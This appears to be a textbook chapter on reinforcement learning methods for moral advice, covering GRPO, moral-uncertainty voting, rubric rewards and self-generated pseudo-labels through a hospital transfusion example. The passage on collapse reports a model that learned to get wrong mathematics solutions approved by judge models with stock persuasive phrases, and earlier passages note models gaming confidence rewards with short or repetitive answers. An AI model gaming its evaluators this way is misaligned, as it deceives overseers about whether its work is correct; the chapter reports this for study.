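To calculate an advantage, the engineer needs an estimate of the average reward for each prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict it. This network is typically as large as the policy, which makes training expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

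advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the hospital adviser writes four drafts that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.141. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the best draft more likely and the worst less likely, while the two average drafts have no effect.

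GRPO also limits each update. With the usual settings, the optimiser stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by 20% in that direction. Most versions also add a KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give the same advantages as the scores above. Lambert's textbook describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers score nearly alike. In mathematics the bias can help, because those prompts include hard problems that only one or two attempts solved. For moral advice, a difference of 0.01 may only reflect a judge's inconsistency, yet it affects the model as much as a difference of 0.2. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division for this reason.

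If all four drafts score 0.6, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if one draft is far better written. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that many groups contained only wrong answers early in training, and many contained only right ones later. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards such groups and samples new ones. *Reasoning Arena* instead has another language model compare the reasoning in the tied answers, then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised performance in mathematics and programming by an average of 7.6% over training without the comparisons. In a moral case, breaking ties this way would add the comparing model's values to those already in the score.

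### Which words earned the score?

A 300-word draft receives one score, but some of its sentences are better than others. Working out which parts deserve the credit is called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a draft scores well because it describes treatment without blood, but also misstates the law, training makes both passages more likely. Over many drafts, the error should become less likely if drafts that contain it score lower than similar drafts without it.

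PPO assigns credit more precisely by using a second network, which predicts after each token how much reward is still to come. If the prediction drops after the legal error, the tokens containing the error receive a lower advantage. Engineers can also train a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument separately. Training one requires someone to judge which steps are sound, and people may disagree about even the opening premise of a moral argument.

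The original GRPO gives each token in a long answer less weight than one in a short answer, because it averages over the tokens within each answer. Yu and colleagues found that this did too little to discourage long, repetitive answers, so they gave all tokens equal weight.

### Moral theories as rewards

The most direct source of a moral score is a moral theory written as a formula. The rule-based labels for self-driving cars did this for one theory at a time. If an engineer is unsure which theory is right, each theory can receive a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the model can maximise the weighted sum:

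R = Σ Cᵢ Wᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Wᵢ is the score that theory i gives the action.

The theories may have no common unit. Suppose the hospital puts 50% credence in each of two theories, one that counts years of life and one that counts violations of autonomy. A forced transfusion gains 40 years and commits one violation. If a violation scores −1, the transfusion's total is 19.5 and the model selects it. If a violation scores −100, the total is −30 and the model selects honoring the refusal. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between years and violations, so the engineer's choice of unit determines the decision.

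Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. They developed two training methods from this principle. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed number of votes to cast for or against any action. Its votes count in proportion to the theory's credence. The programs train against one another, so each learns to vote tactically.

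Variance voting removes the tactics. It estimates the return Qᵢ of each action under theory i, subtracts the average μᵢ over the available actions, and divides by σᵢ, the typical spread of the theory's values across the situations the model encounters. The model takes the action with the highest

Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 1,000 now changes nothing, because σᵢ grows by the same factor.

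They tested the methods in four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit a group of people. In the simplest, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track with one person. Another has two people on the side track and lets the agent push a large man in front of the trolley. A third adds a guard the agent must lie to before it can reach the man, and the fourth adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the rule-based theory counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley.

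With Nash voting, the theory with more credence decided the simplest dilemma regardless of how many people were in danger, because both programs always used their whole budgets. In the version with the large man, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, although diverting it was the obvious compromise. With variance voting, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were close, and diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people in danger rose.

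In a simplified example, two people are in danger in half of the cases and ten in the other half, and diverting the trolley always harms one person. When two people are in danger, variance voting diverts the trolley only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 86%, but when ten are in danger, 42% is enough.

Neither theory would ever choose the doomsday action, which Ecoffet and Lehman score at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the rule-based theory. But adding it to the options greatly widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, and dividing by this larger spread reduces utilitarianism's influence on the remaining choice. The threshold for saving ten people rises from 42% to 78%. The clumsy copies of the transfusion draft had a similar effect on the Borda count.

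Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice theory, implies that no voting rule without randomness can fully avoid such problems. With three or more options, a rule that respects unanimity and ignores irrelevant options must always follow a single theory. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting can choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative. They leave the credences to be set by the designer or by a survey of the people affected, and a survey would again raise the question of whom to ask.

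### Rewards for cooperation

Other researchers have tried moral rewards in games where self-interest leads to a poor result for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximise their own points in a single round end up with 1 point each.

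In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi gave agents moral rewards and had them play such games repeatedly. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. The deontological reward penalised defecting against someone who had cooperated in the previous round. Other rewards based on virtue ethics favoured equal outcomes or kindness, meaning cooperation for its own sake.

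These rewards have different weaknesses. With the points above, the utilitarian reward favours cooperating whatever the other player does, so a selfish opponent can exploit the agent indefinitely. The deontological reward gives no reason to cooperate with someone who has just defected, even if cooperating would end a long run of defections. The equality reward is as high when both players defect as when both cooperate, so two agents trained on it could learn to keep defecting, earning 1 point each, and the designer might not notice this problem until after training.

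The same team fine-tuned a small language model with rewards of this kind in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). The training could undo a selfish strategy that the model had learned, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. These games come with a complete table of points, but somebody would have to invent one for the hospital.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

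If nobody can write down a suitable reward, inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer one that would explain the behaviour of people who seem to act well. Many versions assume that people take a course of action with probability proportional to exp(reward), and find the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to what people did instead of which draft they preferred.

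Many different rewards can always explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that if every action earns zero, any behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Engineers can rule out such cases by adding assumptions, for example that the observed behaviour should earn clearly more reward than the alternatives.

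Other ambiguities matter more in practice. Suppose a hospital's records show that a surgeon respected all 20 competent refusals she encountered. She may value her patients' autonomy, or she may be afraid of losing her licence. Both explanations predict the same 20 decisions, but they predict different ones if the law changes or if nobody would ever find out about a forced transfusion. To learn which is right, the engineer needs cases in which autonomy and self-protection favour different actions, or has to ask the surgeon, because more records of the same kind would fit both explanations.

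People also make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone is not enough to separate people's preferences from their mistakes, even if we favour simple explanations. A doctor who transfuses an unwilling patient may value life above autonomy, or she may value autonomy but wrongly believe that the patient is incompetent, as some of the Lithuanian physicians perhaps did. To infer a reward, an engineer has to assume which actions were mistakes, but much of the disagreement in moral cases is about which actions are mistakes.

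### Scoring advice with a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. They recruited 53 people with doctorates or experience in moral philosophy, more than two thirds of them from the United States and the United Kingdom. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and a second reviewed them. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs the considerations against each other, gives useful advice, and avoids illegal or harmful advice.

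Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer satisfies a positive criterion by doing what it describes, and a negative one by avoiding it. The score is calculated from the absolute values of the weights. It is the total for the satisfied criteria minus the total for the unsatisfied ones, divided by the total for all criteria. Here is an invented rubric for the transfusion case, much shorter than a real one.

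| Criterion | Weight | Draft A: respect the refusal | Draft B: transfuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the patient is competent and informed | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighs her welfare against her autonomy | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes treatment without blood | +2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests calling the ethics committee | +1 | No | Yes |
| Recommends something illegal | −3 | No | Yes |

Draft A satisfies criteria worth 11 and fails one worth 1, so it scores (11 − 1)/12, or 0.83. Draft B satisfies criteria worth 7 and fails criteria worth 5, so it scores (7 − 5)/12, or 0.17. Most of the gap comes from the last criterion, which is about legality. On the other four, which are about the quality of the reasoning, the drafts score 0.78 and 0.56. By including the legality criterion, the expert has nearly decided what the hospital should do.

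Chiu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics favour particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one option and another group did the same for the alternative. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rubrics therefore seem balanced on average, although individual rubrics could still favour one option, with these biases cancelling out across the 30 dilemmas.

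Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so the benchmark also has a length-corrected score. For both scores, a language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

### Does moral training need diverse answers?

*MoReBench* only tests models, but *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned its rubrics into a reward for training. The researchers expected methods that keep a model's answers diverse to suit moral questions, because these questions allow several defensible answers.

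OpenAI's GPT-5 would have been too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training. The team therefore had GPT-5 grade a varied set of answers and trained a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts. On new answers the small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time for the general dilemmas, but only 69% of the time for a set that asks models to reason within a given ethical theory. The reward was

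r = (share of positive weight met) − (share of negative weight met)

In the transfusion example, draft A gets 8/9, or 0.89, and draft B gets 7/9 − 3/3, or −0.22. This formula penalizes negative criteria more heavily than the benchmark's own score does. If a rubric has only one negative criterion, a draft that meets it loses a full point, even if the expert gave it a weight of just −1. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmark's criteria are negative, so some rubrics probably have only one or two.

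Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with five methods. Four of them, PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, aim to maximise the reward. The fifth, FlowRL, aims for a spread of good answers. It is designed to make each answer's probability proportional to p₀(y) exp(βr(y)), where p₀ is the starting model, so the trained model can still produce answers with slightly lower rewards.

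| Method | General dilemmas, Qwen | General dilemmas, Llama | Ethical theories, Qwen | Ethical theories, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These scores are for one answer per dilemma, and averages over eight answers look similar. DAPO scored highest in every comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral training does not necessarily need methods that promote diversity.

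To explain the result, they took 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and mapped them by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one. They also looked at six answers, two each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++, to a question about a fashion blogger whom a brand has offered career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. All six listed the considerations, set out the pros and cons of both options, and recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking to the brand privately.

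These results show that ordinary reward-maximising methods can raise rubric scores, but they are much weaker evidence that diversity is unnecessary, partly because DAPO has its own way of preserving it. The usual limit lets each update raise a token's probability by at most 20%, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Yu and colleagues raised the limit on increases to 28% to preserve unusual answers.

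FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column, as it had in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which did not include DAPO among the main competitors. The ranking of FlowRL, PPO and GRPO is therefore no evidence that moral questions differ from mathematics. DAPO could also be ahead because its original version has no KL penalty, whereas FlowRL's target includes the starting model, which scored only 0.37 to 0.49 on these tests.

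Zhang and colleagues also give no error bars and do not state whether the test dilemmas were separate from the training ones or which judge produced the final scores. DAPO improved the score most on the ethical theories, from 0.45 to 0.76, but the small judge was least reliable there. If that judge also produced the final scores, some of the gain may reflect its errors rather than better answers.

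A more basic problem is that average scores don't measure diversity. Suppose a careful argument scores 0.7 whether it favors respecting the refusal or transfusing. A model that always recommends the same option averages 0.7, and so does a model that recommends each half the time. Because the rubric has no points for covering both sides over several answers, a method that does so scores no higher in the table.

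The clustering has at least two possible explanations. Good moral advice may be more uniform than good mathematics, since most sensible people might tell the blogger to be honest and tactful. Or the rubrics may reward one style, in which a model lists everyone affected, weighs both sides and proposes a compromise. The experts' opposing essays suggest that the rubrics can allow different conclusions, but a high score may still require a familiar format. The map doesn't show which explanation is right either, because software that measures similarity of meaning may place two essays about the same dress close together even if they give opposite advice.

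Another experiment makes the style explanation more plausible. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small language model make moral arguments under five assigned ethical theories, and rewarded it according to its own judgement of their quality. Its style shifted in much the same direction under all five, with more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer of "because" and "though". Its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas also became steadier. Swapping the order of the options changed 6.6% of them, compared with 14.3% before training. Although the reward improved how the model argued, it did not improve its moral judgement, and its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

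A better test of diversity would sample many answers to each dilemma and count the different conclusions they defend. Ethicists on each side could then check whether the model makes their case properly. The most informative dilemmas would be those without an easy compromise, such as whether to transfuse a patient against her will. A blogger's dilemma over a review would be less informative, because the review can be both honest and tactful.

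## Can a model provide its own training signal?

Most of the training signals described so far come from people's judgements, either directly or through a reward model or a small judge. Engineers can also train on labels produced by a language model, called pseudo-labels. These cost far less than experts' labels and work surprisingly well in mathematics. Their value for the case of the patient who refuses blood depends on what it means when a model's answers agree with each other.

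### Letting the answers vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without the correct answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then makes the matching solutions more likely. The next time the question comes up, the updated model writes new solutions, which determine a new pseudo-label.

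On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, this raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 problems but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. The trained models were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which had supplied the first labels.

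He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how training on majority votes changes a model's answers to a single question. The majority answer earns a reward 1 higher than any other answer, so training to the optimum with the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, multiplies its odds by exp(1/β).

Suppose the hospital adviser recommends respecting the refusal in 60% of its drafts, and β = 1. One round of training raises the odds of that recommendation from 1.5 to 4.08, a probability of 80%. Two more rounds, each starting from the newly trained model, raise it to 92% and then 97%. If the adviser had started at 40%, "transfuse" would have won the vote, and after the same three rounds the model would have recommended transfusion 97% of the time. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, as He and colleagues prove. Real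 training moves the probability in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

A vote over a few drafts can also pick the adviser's less favoured answer by chance. If each draft has a 60% chance of favouring respect for the refusal, and the adviser writes only five, "transfuse" wins the vote about 32% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem and notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

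### Confidence as a reward

Voting needs short answers that a program can count. For longer text, engineers can reward the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. One measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. The reward is the average entropy with its sign reversed, so confident text scores higher. Another version of the reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

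A model can improve its score on either measure without making its answers more accurate. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 on the product and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. He and colleagues found that a model trained on the product began to write very short answers. Training on average entropy made the model repeat itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

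### Asking a second model

A model that scores its own text can only strengthen its existing tendencies, so some researchers use another model to score it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards each token by the logarithm of the probability that a second model, the verifier, gives it. A token with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6.

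Gorbett and Shirazi trained six small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to follow everyday instructions. Two large language models compared the answers on 805 prompts, and the trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons with their own starting versions. In a control experiment, a model trained with a verifier that had random parameters still won 55.8%. The same model won at least 59.2% when trained with real verifiers, and 70.0% with the largest, so the verifier's abilities explain much of the gain but not all of it. Gorbett and Shirazi also report that one model matched a version trained with DPO on preference data. The two did about equally well against a third model, but the DPO version won 56% of their direct comparisons.

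This reward favours text that the verifier would be likely to write. Advice to a hospital would score well for being conventional. Conventionality is often a decent guide to quality, but the reward would penalise an unusual argument even if it were right.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask the second model questions instead, such as "Is the answer correct?" or "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" If the evaluator gives probability pₖ to the desired reply to question k, the reward is

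r = Σ wₖ ln pₖ

where the engineer chooses the weights wₖ. With several evaluators, their rewards are averaged, again with weights. The evaluator can even be a copy of the model in training. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own solutions to school mathematics problems using only the question about correctness. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

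In the transfusion case, the choice of questions and weights could determine which draft scores higher. Suppose the evaluator is asked whether the advice protects the patient's life and whether it respects her decision. For draft A, which respects her refusal, it gives "yes" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.95. For draft B, which recommends transfusion, it gives 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, A scores higher, at −1.66 against −2.41 for B. If the engineer doubles the weight on the first question, B scores higher, at −2.51 against −3.27 for A.

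### Written principles

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already trained a model on its own judgements in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their constitution was a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage, the model answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices replaced human comparisons in training a reward model, though people still compared answers for helpfulness.

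Later methods give the written text a larger role. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) trains models to reason through written safety rules before they answer. A second model with access to the rules scores the results. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains the reasons for its principles at length. Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers.

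The more specific a constitution is, the more its writers decide and the less they leave to the model. "Respect the informed refusal of a competent patient" settles the transfusion case. Under "Choose the answer a wise and caring person would give", the answer depends on what the model learned about wisdom and care from its training text.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, starts with neither principles nor a second model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together. They give each set a score:

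U = α × Σ ln P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained model, trained only to continue text, assigns to a label given the other examples and their labels. The constant α balances the two terms.

One illustration uses two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty and the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true. A model can predict the labels for one pair from those for the other if they favour honesty and correct code, because both fit the ordinary idea of harmlessness, but not if they favour honesty and cheating.

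The search typically begins with eight examples that have random labels. The algorithm picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower U, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels. After the search, the engineer can train the model on the resulting labels.

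The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training. The comparison labels are the benchmark's answers, except in the third row, where crowd workers provided them.

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |
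| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the labels were better than most annotators could have provided. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant from a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

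ICM can only find concepts already prominent in the pretrained model. One test used an invented person who prefers any poem containing the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing when labeling which of two poems was better, because the pretrained model did not associate the word "sun" with better poems.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and treats the pretrained model as the best available approximation of the process that produced the data. The most coherent labels are then roughly those that would be least surprising in text like the model's training text. This makes coherence a good guide to arithmetic, but whether it is a good guide to moral questions depends on who wrote the training text.

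### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on majority votes can work almost as well as training on correct answers, even though the votes are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) explained this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each training step adds up the gradients from many questions and changes parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

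Wrong labels therefore do harm mainly when their errors add up. Think of each gradient as an arrow of length s. If B arrows have an average cosine of ρ with each other, the length of their sum is

s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The sum of 100 arrows is 100 times as long as one arrow if they all point the same way, but only 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated and ρ is near 0. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.022 between the gradients from correct answers, and only about 0.0004 between the errors that voting introduced.

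Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and the errors they add to the gradient are as long as the correct gradients but unrelated to each other. In a batch of 100, the summed error is 31% as long as the summed correct signal. In a batch of 10,000, it is only 4% as long. If the errors had the same average cosine with each other as the correct gradients do, the summed error in the larger batch would still be 30% as long as the correct signal, so increasing the batch size would hardly help.

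The researchers tested this by corrupting correct labels. Reversing 20% of them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed the same share by length, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29. With about 31% reversed this way, it was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

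Individual training steps worked equally well with votes and with correct answers, but the results differed after 20 steps. The model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of the MATH-500 problems before training, 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where many people share the same misconception.

Moral errors may well be biased in the same direction. When competent patients refused treatment, METHAD's early mistakes all favoured treating them. If a language model had the same tendency, adding more of these cases to the batch would reinforce the error instead of averaging it out.

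### Collapse and its remedies

He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five self-generated rewards, including majority voting and several measures of confidence. Accuracy rose at first with all five and later fell, while the reward from voting kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Runs collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. This helps explain why test-time training works, since it often uses very small sets of questions.

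In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the decline to a loop in which wrong pseudo-labels make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong pseudo-labels. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left the wrong labels out of training. This is compatible with the results of Wilson and colleagues, who followed much shorter runs and found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than expected by chance.

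Voting also removes variety. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes voting for discarding every minority answer, however good its reasoning. Losing wrong answers does no harm in arithmetic, but if 40% of the adviser's drafts defend a view held by a minority of ethicists, the same training would eventually remove that view.

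Using more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rentschler and Roberts kept training their self-judging model until it learned to get wrong solutions approved with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They then used the average verdict of four different models as the reward. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned phrases that won approval from most of the judges.

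Supplying a few correct answers helped much more. When the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues obtained correct labels for 20% of the questions. They trained a classifier to select the questions where a correct label would change the advantages most, and dropped other doubtful questions. This method consistently beat voting alone and substantially narrowed the gap with training on correct labels for every question.

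Engineers can also be stricter about which votes they trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when the consensus is strong, and uses other answers as examples of what to avoid. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reward the majority answer only if software can prove it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. If no proof succeeds, they penalise the majority answer and spread the reward over the others. Their models matched those trained on correct answers and gave more varied solutions.

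Labels for the transfusion case would have to come from paid ethicists, and the seven would give different labels from the three. A proof could show that respecting the refusal follows from certain premises, but the doctor who wants to transfuse would reject one of them.

### Coherent moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, January 2026) applied ICM to morality. It used a sample of 2,024 claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", from Norm Bank, the set of crowd workers' judgements used to train Delphi. For each of four open models, ICM's labels matched the crowd workers' at least 81% of the time. This was better than asking the chat versions of the same models directly.

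They also used ETHICS, a benchmark that sorts moral questions by type. With one Mistral model, ICM reached 96% on everyday right and wrong but only 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. On a third test, about the human rights of 213 social groups, the average error rate fell from 12.0% for the pretrained models to 4.1%.

Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples. ICM labelled 4,000 of them. A first reward model learned from these and labelled the rest, and the final model learned from the whole set. It was right on 71.3% to 75.4% of new judgements, which they describe as close to a model trained on human labels. They also used this reward model and the human-labelled one to train an assistant each with reinforcement learning. After 10,000 training episodes, the assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of comparisons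 with the other. They do not say who or what judged these comparisons, so it is hard to tell what the winning assistant did better.

As with METHAD, accuracy here means agreement with the people who supplied the labels. The study shows that engineers can recover common moral opinions without paying for new labels, but not that those opinions are correct. It concludes that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but a model could also score well by predicting what people usually say. Some of the test material was public before companies trained these models, so the training data may have included some of the answers.

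The questions were also relatively easy. ETHICS excluded ambiguous items and required strong agreement, for example from four out of five annotators. This requirement would have excluded a case that split the Lithuanian physicians 53 to 47.

### What does agreement show?

In mathematics, agreement is evidence partly because a problem has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model is right only 20% of the time but its mistakes are spread over 40 other numbers at 2% each, a majority vote will still pick the correct answer. The hospital's question has only two main answers, so most mistakes will land on the same one and can win the vote.

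The 64 drafts from one model are also not independent opinions. They come from the same parameters and training text, so the vote is more like asking one well-read person 64 times. A second model helps less than a second person might, because different companies train on much of the same public writing. If one model were trained mostly on the writings of doctors who would transfuse, and another mostly on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, each could label a thousand refusals coherently, but their labels would be opposite.

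*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses this dependence on training text to infer what different groups think. On a survey of global opinion, a model predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy when given ICM's labels as examples, compared with 71.2% when given people's real answers. ICM's labels worked well for Turkey and Jordan, but brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions for Brazil worse. Coherence is evidence again here because what people told the survey is a matter of fact, and researchers can check those answers to find where the method fails.

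Without such a check, a failure can go unnoticed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. With most methods, the labels followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. They also mixed mathematics problems with claims about what society ought to do. An ideal method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the methods were about equally confident about both. ICM itself might do better, since the team tested only a related method that uses less compute. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a confident pseudo-label to mean that the moral question is settled.

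### Coherence as justification

A serious reply is that people also justify moral views by making them fit together. John Rawls described this method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. We start with judgements we are confident about, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever seems weaker when they conflict. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of chemotherapy but not of a blood transfusion has to find a relevant difference or change her mind about one of them. Like a model, she has no external source of correct answers, and her starting judgements came from her upbringing and colleagues, much as a model's came from its training text.

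ICM resembles this process in that it revises individual labels to fit the rest. But Rawls wanted to start from considered judgements, made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake in the outcome. ICM starts with a few random labels and a model of what people write, including what they write when angry, misinformed or joking. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that coherence adds little if the starting beliefs have no credibility of their own, since a set of prejudices can be coherent. His objection is stronger against ICM than against Rawls's method, because ICM makes no attempt to choose credible starting points.

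The two processes also revise different things. A person seeking equilibrium can give up a principle after hearing a good argument. ICM's search revises only the labels, while the model's parameters stay fixed, as do the associations that make one label predict another. It changes a label because another would be more predictable, whether or not there is a good reason for the change. If most writing about unconventional religious believers were dismissive, the most predictable labels could be ones that dismissed their refusals.

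Even reaching a reflective equilibrium might not settle the transfusion case. The doctor who puts life first and the doctor who puts autonomy first could each reach one with different principles and opposite verdicts. Rawls's method would then justify each doctor's view to that doctor, but the hospital could not use it to decide which doctor to follow.

Coherence is more useful for finding mistakes. A coherence check would have caught Delphi's contradictory verdicts on killing one person to save others. A hospital could use ICM to search its ethics committee's past decisions for cases that the other decisions do not predict. If the committee had respected nine patients' refusals and overridden a tenth, its members could reread the tenth file. They might find that the patient was confused, or that she was as competent as the other nine.

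## What does evolutionary search need instead of labels?

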